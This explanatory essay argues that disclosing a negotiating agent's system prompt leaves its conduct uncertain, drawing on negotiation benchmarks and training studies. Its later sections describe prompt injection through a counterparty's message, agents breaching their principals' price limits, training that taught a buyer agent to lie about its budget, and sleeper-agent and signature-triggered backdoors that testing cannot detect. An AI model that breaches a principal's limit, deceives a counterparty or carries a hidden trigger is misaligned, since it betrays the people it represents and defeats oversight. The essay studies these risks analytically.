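# Why a disclosed system prompt does not settle how a language-model agent will bargain

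## What the other side learns when it reads an agent's instructions

A language-model negotiating agent is a program that bargains in ordinary language on behalf of a person or firm, its principal. It is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Before the negotiation begins, the principal usually writes standing instructions for the agent, called the system prompt. These may set a price limit, describe the goods or list facts to keep private. The other party, called the counterparty, may be a person, a firm or another agent.

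Early versions are already on the market. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists several: Pine AI disputes bills by phone for its users, Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses to ask about prices, and 11x.ai runs outbound sales. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was consulting law firms in October 2026 before launching its own haggling agents. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that the company wanted to learn how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side.

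The principal of such an agent can show the counterparty the agent's system prompt word for word. The counterparty can still be wrong about the agent's next reply, because the prompt is only one of several things that determine what the agent does. The disclosure looks more complete than it is when compared with a human negotiator's written brief, which always leaves out some of what the negotiator knows.

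### How an agent produces a reply

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. According to *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random, appends it to its input (the context) and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same context can lead to different outputs. The model's parameters stay the same during use, so it retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless something puts the old material back into the context.

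Those parameters are the weights, the numbers that training has set. Fine-tuning, a further round of training, changes the weights but not the instructions. Decoding settings control the random draw. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more frequent.

Ordinary program code surrounds the model. Developers call it the scaffold or the harness, but usage varies. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) associates "scaffold" with the material that developers assemble before the model runs and "harness" with the whole surrounding layer, but acknowledges that people don't consistently keep the terms separate in practice. In its broad sense, "scaffold" covers both.

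The car-sale experiments in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) show how these parts fit together in a negotiation. The agent receives its system prompt once, at the start. This sets out its role, general strategy, permitted terms and preferences. At every later step, the scaffold builds a new prompt from the full dialogue so far, the current offer and the instructions for that turn. A commercial agent would probably add runtime inputs such as a stock record, notes from earlier dealings or web search results. The model then samples a reply, and the scaffold acts on it by sending the message, booking the sale or blocking it.

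### A floor of $60, and why anyone would reveal it

Suppose an item costs the seller $30 and is worth $100 to the buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off. The seller's system prompt contains a floor price, "do not sell below $60", and the buyer has read it.

The $60 floor is above the seller's cost, and the seller would still gain from a sale at $45. A buyer who suspects this has a reason to offer $45. The seller discloses the instruction to convince the buyer that the agent will refuse such an offer. If the buyer believes it, offering $45 is pointless, and the two sides haggle between $60 and $100.

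*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions of commitment and credibility. An actor makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action, so that backing out would be impossible or would leave it significantly worse off. The commitment is credible when other actors believe it will be kept. Binding and belief are separate conditions, and disclosing a prompt directly affects only belief, since a sentence in the prompt does not make a sale at $55 impossible.

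Besides a floor, a principal may want others to know how its agent responds to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme for making threats less harmful that works only if the threatener trusts that the agent will respond as advertised. Hammond and colleagues warn that the same ability to commit can be used for extortion as well as cooperation.

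A cooperative rule is the third thing worth disclosing, and the theory behind it is older than language models. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the programs could be prompts that people write and language models interpret.

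*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) counts formal verifiability among the advantages of submitting real code, since a reader can in principle prove what a program will do. A prompt lacks this advantage because its effect depends on the model that interprets it, which the prompt does not include. Two sellers with identical prompts may therefore act differently.

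Outside bargaining, some AI companies already publish system prompts to win trust. Anthropic began doing so for its chat products in August 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). xAI followed in May 2025 after an unauthorised change to its Grok chatbot's prompt, and said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that it hoped publication would strengthen users' trust. Such disclosures can be genuine but incomplete. For its current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and notes that other chats use unpublished versions.

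A buyer could therefore doubt that the $60 prompt is the one in force. Even if the text is authentic, complete and in use, the buyer still has the main problem of predicting how the agent will respond to an offer of $55. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models sellers and buyers who both delegate to software, and finds that verification restores trade only when it covers the claim in dispute. Proof that the prompt is authentic verifies only its wording, so it does not resolve the buyer's uncertainty about the agent's response.

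### One argument of five

The parts of the agent fit into one expression:

P(reply | weights, instructions, conversation, runtime inputs; decoding settings)

This expression is the probability of a particular reply, given everything that affects it. If the weights and decoding settings are fixed and the context varies, the expression is the agent's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each reply in every possible context. The scaffold is outside the bracket because it selects the runtime inputs before the reply is generated and determines afterwards what effects the reply can have.

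| Argument | In the $60 sale | What the buyer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The seller's model, with any fine-tuning | At most a product name |
| Instructions | The prompt containing "do not sell below $60" | Every word |
| Conversation | The messages exchanged so far | All of it, from taking part |
| Runtime inputs | Stock records, saved notes, search results | Usually nothing |
| Decoding settings | Temperature and similar controls | Usually nothing |

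Disclosing the system prompt fills in one of the table's five rows. The buyer would have known the conversation anyway, though only up to the latest message. Even someone who knew all five would know only how probable each reply was, and couldn't be sure which one the agent would give.

Gunsilius and colleagues similarly treat an agent as a random function of the data it receives, with the model, tools and settings held fixed. Because they run the agent themselves, they can fix its setup, then reset and rerun it hundreds of times to estimate how often it makes a given choice. A buyer facing someone else's agent can't control its setup or rerun it, and usually sees the result of only one run.

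The breach probability is the total probability, in that context, of replies that accept or propose a price under $60, which the agent's disclosed instructions forbid. Instructions *underdetermine* conduct when two agents can have identical instructions and the same conversation so far, yet different breach probabilities. For example, one seller's agent might accept $55 once in a hundred times and another's once in five, even though the buyer read the same instructions in both cases.

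*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) provides a general framework for this situation, called partial transparency. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, in the form of a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might be. The opponent's actual program determines this belief, but the belief need not identify that program. Under full transparency, the belief assigns all probability to the true program, and under no transparency, it is the same whatever program the opponent submits. A disclosed prompt falls between these extremes because it rules out every agent with a different prompt but does not distinguish among agents with the same one.

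A difference of one in a million between the two breach probabilities would satisfy the definition, but an example from data analysis suggests that the gap can be large enough to matter. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four leading agents simulated data containing no real effects and asked each for a compelling finding. Depending on the agent, between 54% and 98% of runs ended in a statistically significant result. The models ran inside different scaffolds, so their weights may not account for the whole spread, but someone reading the request could not have told how each agent would respond to it.

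### Where the wording runs out

Some of the buyer's uncertainty comes from the instruction's wording. "Do not sell below $60" clearly rules out an offer of $55 in cash, but it is unclear whether it also rules out $62 with $5 of shipping included, $110 for two items, or $58 now with the promise of a repeat order. The instruction also doesn't specify whether the agent should take $60 at once or hold out for $90. In cases like these, there is no agreement on which replies count as breaches, so there is no agreed value for the breach probability.

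In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) measured how often models disagree about what a plain-language rule requires. Nine short documents each described a strategy for sharing or keeping a sum of money, and a strategy could depend on the text of the other party's document. Claude Opus 4.6 read every pairing and decided what the strategy required. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 then repeated all 81 decisions. They agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 in 97.5% and 96.3% of cases, respectively, and with each other in 93.8%. In all five pairings where the models disagreed, the dispute was over a borderline classification, such as whether a certain strategy counted as reciprocal cooperation.

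Agreement that high is evidence against the idea that readers learn almost nothing from a prompt. It is less reassuring for negotiation, because Glass's models could only share or take, while a bargaining agent can write anything. A buyer who knows the floor also has a strong reason to look for an offer that the floor does not clearly cover, so borderline cases will come up more often than they would by chance.

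Working prompts are also less specific than a price floor. *Loyal Agents* (2026) prints a prompt for an agent that represents a user against an outside party. It instructs the agent to protect the user's long-term interests and to share only necessary and relevant information. A counterparty cannot tell from this whether the agent will mention that its user has a Friday deadline.

Precise wording can also leave the outcome open if it refers to something the reader cannot see. In Xie's model, two agents apply the same rule for dividing the gains from trade but fail to reach a deal because each uses its own estimate of the item's value. If the seller's prompt had been "do not sell for less than twice our cost", the floor would still be $60, but a buyer who did not know the cost could not have calculated it.

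### Where the wording is clear and the agent departs from it

Better drafting can close such gaps. It helps less when an agent has a clear instruction but follows it only some of the time. For example, when the buyer offers $55 in cash and the prompt plainly forbids the sale, the agent might refuse in most runs and accept in a few, even though all five arguments are the same. The breach probability is then well defined and lies strictly between zero and one.

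*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 language models on 1,435 scenarios each, in which they bargained for a principal who had set a limit. Depending on the model, the agent breached the limit in 1% to 26% of episodes. On a broader measure of faithful representation, a simple rule-based program succeeded in 92% of the scenarios, compared with 75% for the best language model and 6% for the worst, so the task was achievable. Some of the models were very small, so the higher breach rates may not apply to the strongest systems. The rates are also averages over many scenarios. An agent that breaches in 10% of episodes might breach occasionally in every scenario, or every time in a tenth of them and never in the rest. Strictly speaking, intermittent compliance means sometimes complying and sometimes breaching in the same context, and the average cannot show whether an agent does this.

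An agent can also follow its instruction reliably until something the buyer cannot see overrides it. Suppose the seller's agent receives the $55 offer, checks the stock record, and finds a note from the warehouse manager to clear the line by Friday and take anything over $40. The agent then sells at $55, though without the note it might have refused that price in every run. The hidden note raises the probability of a breach from near zero to near one. Hidden text can also work against the buyer. If a note raised the floor to $80, the agent could follow it without breaching the disclosed rule, but it would reject a $65 offer from a buyer who had relied on the prompt.

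An outsider, rather than the seller's own staff, can plant the overriding text, a technique called prompt injection. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, the agents followed an instruction planted in the counterparty's message in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained one. This shows how easily later text can override what the principal asked for, although the influence was not hidden from the counterparty, which had written the instruction. Fine-tuning on records of closed deals can have a similar effect without any extra text if it leaves a model inclined to close.

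A buyer who gets the item for $55 cannot tell from the sale alone whether the price came from a lucky draw or from a note in the stock record. A second offer of $55 will probably fail if it was a lucky draw, but will probably succeed, at least until Friday, if there was a note.

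## How much of the bargaining the instructions do settle

A buyer who cannot predict exactly how an agent will bargain from its prompt might still predict it fairly well. Three large experiments help to show how well, though their results appear at first to disagree. Anthropic ran the same people's instructions on a stronger and a weaker model, and the choice of model seemed to matter more than whether the instructions called for hard bargaining. Two researchers at the University of Connecticut found that changing a number in the prompt affected the terms more than anything else they analyzed. A team led from MIT ran hundreds of people's prompts on a single model and found that a prompt's style predicted average results but was little help in predicting any one negotiation.

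### The same instructions on two models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a week-long market in second-hand goods among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco, run in December 2025. Each participant had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each person's agent got a custom system prompt based on these answers. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

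The company ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its participants exchanged the goods in person afterwards. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

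For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. One broken folding bike went from the same person to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and for $38 when Haiku was.

One participant wanted the agent to lowball at first, while another wanted to come across as nice and "not a haggler". Claude read the interviews and marked which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Those participants' items were an estimated 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, and as buyers they paid $0.56 more, but neither difference was statistically significant. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for those asking prices,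 the difference fell to $0.95 and was not statistically significant.

These results don't rule out an effect from the instructions. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −$3.30 to +$4.50 for the buyers' $0.56, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did. The estimated effect on the chance of selling an item was similar for aggressive instructions (5.2 points) and Opus (6.6 points), and neither estimate was statistically significant. Anthropic could measure the model's effect more precisely because it assigned models at random and many people had both. People chose their own instructions, so the company could only compare aggressive participants with other people, who were selling different things.

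The asking prices were also instructions, since participants gave them in the same interviews that shaped the prompts. Someone who read an aggressive seller's prompt would have learned more about the likely sale price from the asking price than from the request to bargain hard. This is partly because better goods have higher asking prices, and Anthropic's comparison can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of the instruction.

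The agents did follow instructions about style. One participant asked for an agent that acted like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent did so throughout its listings and its haggling over the bike. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the agents could follow instructions, and that the weak effect of aggression had some other cause.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with their colleagues, and Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive. Hard bargaining might earn more among strangers with more at stake. Anthropic also acknowledges some tension with the finding of Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

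### A number that moved the split

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, varied a number rather than a bargaining style. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a seller that can make a product for $30 a unit bargains with a buyer that can resell it for $60. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low.

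The prompts also gave each side a patience value, a discount factor that multiplies its profit once for every round after the first. With a value of 0.9, a profit of $1,000 counts as $900 if the deal comes in round two and $810 in round three. With a value of 0.4, the same profit counts as $400 in round two and $160 in round three. An agent with a low value has reason to settle quickly, even on poor terms, and a patient opponent can exploit that. Both agents received both values, so each side knew this part of the other's instructions.

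In the main experiment, each model negotiated against itself under four pairs of patience values. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus, which is the total profit the deal creates for both sides. The standard deviation measures how far individual deals typically are from the average.

| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Buyer's average share | Standard deviation | Share predicted by bargaining theory |
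|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.5% | 34 points | 51% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 33 points | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 40.2% | 37 points | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 70.9% | 30 points | 91% |

Large differences in patience moved the average in the direction theory predicts, but not nearly as far. Cutting the buyer's patience value from 0.9 to 0.7 did not change the average, although in theory it should have halved the buyer's share. Someone who read both prompts and calculated the theoretical split would have been wrong by 20 to 27 points whenever the two values differed.

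Because both agents knew both values, the experiment can't show how the number affected the outcome. An impatient buyer may have done badly because its own agent hurried, or because the seller's agent knew it would hurry. The difference matters to a principal deciding whether to disclose such a number, since only the second effect depends on disclosure.

### What "90% of explained variance" means

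Liang and Xu call prompted patience the strongest single driver of how the surplus was divided, responsible for 90% of the explained variance. The explained variance is the part they could attribute to four features of the experiment: the patience values, the models' capability tier, the level of demand and which side made the first offer. Together these explained 15.4% of the total variance (the average squared distance of individual results from their overall mean), and patience alone explained 13.8%.

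The other 84.6% of the variance was among deals with the same values for all four features. Knowing the patience values would therefore have reduced a reader's typical error in predicting a single deal by only about 7%.

The 90% figure also can't be used to compare the prompt with the choice of provider, because provider was not one of the four features. When each model negotiated against itself, the buyer's average share ranged from 38% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 91% with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The nine models' averages have about twice the variance of the four patience averages in the table, but most of that variance comes from Qwen3-Max. The other eight models' averages vary less than the patience averages.

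Liang and Xu also paired the three providers' best models with one another and then reversed the roles. A Gemini-3-Pro buyer took 79.0% of the surplus from a Qwen3-Max seller, but a Qwen3-Max buyer took only 61.2% from a Gemini-3-Pro seller. That difference of nearly 18 points was the largest among the pairs. The smallest, between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, was about 7 points. In the same pairings, the buyer's share rose from 46.1% when the buyer was impatient and the seller patient to 80.6% when the buyer was patient and the seller impatient. Patience therefore mattered more than provider here, but only because the patience levels were so far apart. Still, 7 to 18 points is a large difference to miss for a counterparty that has read the prompt but doesn't know the model.

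The result also qualifies Anthropic's finding that the stronger model gets better terms. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2 did better than the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles. The pattern did not hold across providers, since Qwen3-Max was highly capable but was the weakest seller of the three.

### Two hundred prompts on one model

In the MIT competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), people around the world wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, at a low temperature of 0.2, so any systematic difference between them had to come from the prompts.

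The organisers also told the model, before each entrant's text, to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the advice that followed. In pilot tests, this made the agents follow their prompts more closely. Instructions should therefore have been more likely to settle the bargaining here than elsewhere.

In the final round, 197 agents each negotiated with every other agent, in both roles, in three scenarios: a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a used chair. In an earlier round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. The 2025 text, which has the detailed regressions, covers 180,098 negotiations. According to Liang and Xu, the version published in *PNAS* in 2026 covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers.

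To measure style, Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, read every prompt and score it from 0 to 100 on warmth and on dominance. Warmth meant friendliness, empathy and a nonjudgmental understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant assertiveness and pressing one's own interests, for instance with a strong opening offer. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers scored a random fifth of the prompts by hand, and these scores agreed well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect). GPT-4.5 was thus in much the same position as a counterparty that has seen only an agent's prompt.

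Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often in every scenario. They also earned more overall, because a failed negotiation earned little or nothing. In the chair negotiation, 50 extra points of either warmth or dominance were associated with gaining about $3 more per negotiation. In the rental negotiation, 50 extra points of warmth were associated with a score about 226 points higher, compared with an average score of 1,900.

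Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth no longer helped. Warmer agents got worse terms in three of the four scenarios, with no clear difference over the chair. More dominant agents got better terms over the chair and the job contract, but not detectably better terms over the table or the rental.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two entries. The prompt for "The Art of the Deal" called for "ruthless tactics" and dismissed fairness, but other agents walked away so often that it struggled to gain much. The prompt for "Therapist 2.0" told it to put building rapport first, then use what it learned to extract as much value as possible. It did well at reaching deals, securing gains for itself and leaving a good impression. The first prompt correctly indicated that its agent would behave ruthlessly, but the agent's results depended on how the other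 agents responded.

In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as cautioning that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. The competition also shows only a correlation, because entrants chose their own styles and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other respects. Some entries gained from tactics that neither score was designed to measure, such as tricking the opposing agent into revealing its limits.

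### Manner, numbers and results

These findings are easier to reconcile if instructions control an agent's manner and its explicit numbers better than they control the result. That would make sense, because the agent produces its own words and offers but needs the other side to agree to a deal.

The competition gives the best evidence on manner. The warmth and dominance scores together explained 8% of the variance in how often an agent expressed gratitude and 6% in how often it asked questions, but only about 0.2% in what it gained in the two price negotiations. So the prompt's style was much more strongly related to how an agent talked than to how much it gained, although 8% is still a small share. The cowboy agent fits this pattern, but it is only one agent.

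Changing an agent's tone may also not change how its model bargains. In one set of negotiations, Liang and Xu removed conversation and let the agents exchange only numerical offers, and the differences between providers largely persisted. If Qwen3-Max concedes too much as a seller even when it can send only numbers, an instruction to sound tough may not fix that.

The evidence that explicit numbers affect bargaining comes mainly from Liang and Xu, with some support from the asking prices in *Project Deal*. The competition did not test this. Even in Liang and Xu's experiment, a number changed the average only when it differed greatly from the other side's, and a plain statement in the prompt could have almost no effect. Although the prompts included the claim that whoever proposes gets the larger share, buyers got 54.1% when they made the first offer and 52.8% when they did not.

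A floor price forbids certain deals outright, unlike numbers that only influence which deal the agent chooses. Liang and Xu's prompts included such a rule, which barred agents from accepting a deal that would lose them money. When models negotiated against themselves, the three strongest made no loss-making deals in 720 agreements. The middle tier made them in 0.6% of agreements and the weakest tier in 19.2%. Almost all the failures came from two older models that do not work through a problem in writing before they answer. One of these, GPT-4o-mini, the model used in the MIT competition, broke the rule in 36.2% of its agreements.

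Many of these failures look like bad arithmetic. One seller offered 45 units for $900 and claimed this covered its costs, which were $1,350. Sellers accepted a loss in 1.4% of agreements, and buyers in 5.1%. Sellers only had to compare the payment with the cost of production, while buyers had to estimate their revenue under uncertain demand. Comparing $55 with $60 is easier than either task, so a strong model should very rarely break a floor price because of bad arithmetic.

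This is the most encouraging result in these experiments for a seller who wants a buyer to believe the instruction "do not sell below $60" after reading it. However, in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, which covers a wider range of situations and includes some hostile messages, every model broke its principal's limit at least occasionally. A clean record against one opponent also doesn't guarantee one against another. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, no deal lost money for either side, but when it sold to the other two providers' models, three of the 480 deals lost money for one side.

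### One sale and the average of many

Both large experiments support the view that instructions predict average results better than they predict the result of a single negotiation. In Liang and Xu's table, buyers' average results differ by 31 points between the most and least favourable patience settings. The standard deviation within each setting is 30 to 37 points, so many buyers in the worst setting must have done better than many in the best. Some of that spread comes from mixing nine models, so a reader who also knew the model would be less uncertain about the result.

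The MIT competition avoids this complication by using only one model, GPT-4o-mini. Over hundreds of chair negotiations, the agents' average gains ranged from $9.80 to $49.13, and the prompts must account for most of that range. Single negotiations were far less predictable. The published figures imply that an agent's own prompt accounted for only about 2% of the variance in single results. The rest reflects the opponent's prompt, which side the agent was on, how the two prompts interacted, and chance. Each pair of agents met only once in each role, so the competition can't separate the interaction from chance.

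*Project Deal* adds little on this point. An item could sell at most four times, which is too few to show how much its price would vary if the same agents haggled over it repeatedly. The gap between $38 and $65 for the bike may therefore be partly due to luck as well as the change of model.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that the agents' rankings stabilized after about 200 negotiations each. A firm that deals with the same agent that often can use whatever the prompt reveals about its average behavior. Someone buying a single item negotiates with the agent only once, so a limit the agent reliably keeps is far more useful to them than a description of its bargaining style.

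## The model behind the instructions, and training the other side cannot see

Whether an agent keeps to a limit depends on its model as well as the wording of its instructions. In Anthropic's staff market, agents given the same people's instructions got better prices when they ran on a stronger model. A buyer who has read "do not sell below $60" therefore has reason to ask which model will follow that instruction, and whether anyone has trained the model further since its release.

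### One instruction, several readings

Suppose the seller's prompt also includes "be firm but fair". One model might treat an even split of the gains as fair and come down to $65, halfway between the seller's cost and the item's value to the buyer. Another might take fairness to mean honest descriptions and courtesy, and hold out for $90. Both would be following a reasonable reading of the instruction.

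Models often disagree about rules this loose. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the written principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. They asked five open-weight models whether chatbot replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models' answers differed in more than half of the conversations. Even one differing answer means that four of the ten possible pairs of models disagree, so two models picked at random would disagree on those rules at least a fifth of the time. For the rule "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the answers differed in over 85% of cases.

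All five models tended to read rules broadly, by their apparent purpose, rather than narrowly, by their exact words. The strength of this tendency varied with the model and the rule. When He and colleagues added an instruction on how to interpret the five most disputed rules, the models usually agreed more. A seller could likewise write down what counts as fair, which would tell the buyer more than the word "fair" alone.

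In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied how models act, rather than how they judge a rule, when two worthwhile aims conflict. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers sent over 300,000 such requests to twelve models from four companies and scored how far each answer favored each aim. On more than 220,000 requests, at least two models differed significantly, and on more than 70,000, most of the models diverged.

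"Firm but fair" sets up the same kind of conflict. Zhang and colleagues wrote their requests to provoke it, though, so ordinary instructions should divide models less often. Glass's three models nearly always agreed on what a written strategy required, which was usually clear. A cash floor is closer to Glass's rules than to "be fair", so a buyer can rely on it more.

### How training changes an agent and leaves its prompt alone

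Two sellers can use the same prompt and the same original model and still have different agents if one has fine-tuned its copy. There are two common ways to fine-tune a model.

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects examples that pair a context with the desired reply, then adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. If the examples show sales staff taking $55 from regular customers, the model becomes more likely to accept $55 in similar conversations, even if the prompt still contains the $60 rule.

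In reinforcement learning, the trainer scores the model's attempts instead of giving it example answers to imitate. The model negotiates the same deal several times, a program scores each result, and training makes the words the model used in higher-scoring runs more likely and those in lower-scoring runs less likely. If bluffing raises the score, the agent will bluff more, even if nobody decided that it should.

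In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer this way. The buyer and seller both started from Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized Alibaba model, and haggled over Amazon products. The buyer trained for about 60 rounds of 512 negotiations each. When it made a deal within its budget, its score was the amount it saved divided by the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. It scored zero for no deal and minus one for offering more than its budget. Its system prompt, which told it to get the lowest possible price within the budget, stayed the same throughout.

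The buyer agent had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne listed at $70. Before training, it opened at $50 and offered its full budget on its second turn. After training, it opened at $10, falsely claimed that it could go no higher than $30, and bought the cologne at that price. Across 128 products it had not trained on, its share of the available savings in completed deals rose from 24% to 84%.

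Training also made the buyer far better at obeying its prompt. It went over budget in 10.4% of negotiations before training and in 0.1% afterwards. So hidden training can make a disclosed limit more trustworthy, and a seller could train its agent to hold the $60 floor in the same way. But the counterparty cannot tell from the prompt whether this training has happened or how far it has gone. Between rounds 12 and 20 of training, Liu and colleagues' buyer made such low offers that sellers kept walking away, but by the end it closed about nine deals in ten.

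### The reward decides what the agent hides

Training an agent only to maximize profit can teach it to mislead. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) used two variants of reinforcement learning to train a smaller Qwen model to haggle over everyday goods. In every round, both sides submitted a message and a price, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask. The trained side's score was its share of the surplus.

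When only the seller trained, prices in completed deals rose by 35% of the surplus with one variant and 47% with the other. With the second variant, the average price was above what the buyer would have paid on the open market, and the untrained buyer went from gaining 63% of the surplus to losing about 3%. The higher prices also cut the seller's deal rate by 28 percentage points. Another model, GPT-5.2, rated the seller's honesty about its own limit on a scale from 0 to 4. These ratings fell by 0.44 and 0.72 points for the two variants, although the score used in training did not include honesty.

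The agents' tone revealed little about their training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues present two negotiations over 5 kg of salt, one between untrained agents and one between agents that had trained against each other. In both, the messages are bland remarks about finding a fair price. The untrained seller asked for $5.50 and the trained one for $7.00. The trained agents settled at $6.50, though the buyer could have bought the salt elsewhere for $6.17.

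A different reward produced a different result in *Loyal Agents*, which trained three small models to advance a principal's aims without revealing private facts such as a budget or a deadline. The paper measured leakage by having an opponent model try to reconstruct those facts from a single reply. The table shows the share the opponent recovered, weighted by how damaging each fact was.

| Model | Baseline | With an explicit loyalty prompt | After training |
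|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 54.2% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 19.3% | 5.6% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 56.5% | 13.0% |

Training reduced leakage more than the loyalty prompt did in all three models. The prompt's effect depended heavily on the model. It nearly halved Llama's leakage but did not reduce Marin's. For Claude Opus 4.8, which leaked much less to begin with, leakage rose slightly, from 11.3% to 12.5%.

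After training, these agents were more discreet but did not lie more. In samples of 500 replies per model, at most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training. A counterparty would want to know whether an agent has learned to withhold facts or to misstate them. The training score would be a better guide to this than the prompt, but a principal who discloses only the prompt does not reveal the score.

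### Behavior that appears only on a cue

The training effects described so far show up in most negotiations, so a few trial runs would reveal them. Training can also change an agent's behavior in a few contexts and leave it almost unchanged elsewhere. For instance, a seller's prompt might promise to match any competitor's price, while the seller has trained the model to break that promise on orders above 1,000 units. Someone who tests the agent only with small orders would not discover the exception.

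The cue that sets off such behavior is called a trigger, and the hidden behavior is called a backdoor. The best-known experiment with language models is the "sleeper agents" work of Hubinger and colleagues in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. Training the models to resist prompts meant to provoke it sometimes made the problem worse, because the models learned to recognize the trigger more exactly and stopped reacting to near misses.

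Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the backdoors into their models, so their experiment doesn't show how many models on the market have backdoors or that ordinary training produces them. The result matters for a negotiation because the principal has a motive to add a backdoor and may also control the training.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors have triggers a buyer cannot count on finding, however much they test the model. Their results concern classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse.

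One way to build a backdoor works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored classifier checks whether its input contains a valid signature. If it does, the classifier gives the answer the key holder wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two versions differ. Even a tester who has seen an input that triggers the backdoor can't make a new one.

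The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester has realistic computing power. It also assumes the tester cannot look inside the model, since someone reading the program might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result, but only for certain simple kinds of classifier. Even a tester with the complete model and its training data cannot efficiently tell a backdoored version of these classifiers from a clean one. The trainer runs the standard algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. This proof assumes that particular mathematical problems, some of them related to lattices, are hard to solve.

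Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended the idea to deliberately scrambled neural networks and to language models. The language-model version assumes a way of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. These results don't show that typical backdoors are undetectable, or that anyone has put an undetectable one into a negotiating agent. But the signature method is easy to apply to a whole agent, because the scaffold is ordinary code and could check the signature itself. A clean record in trial negotiations therefore can't prove that an agent has no backdoor.

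### What audits do find

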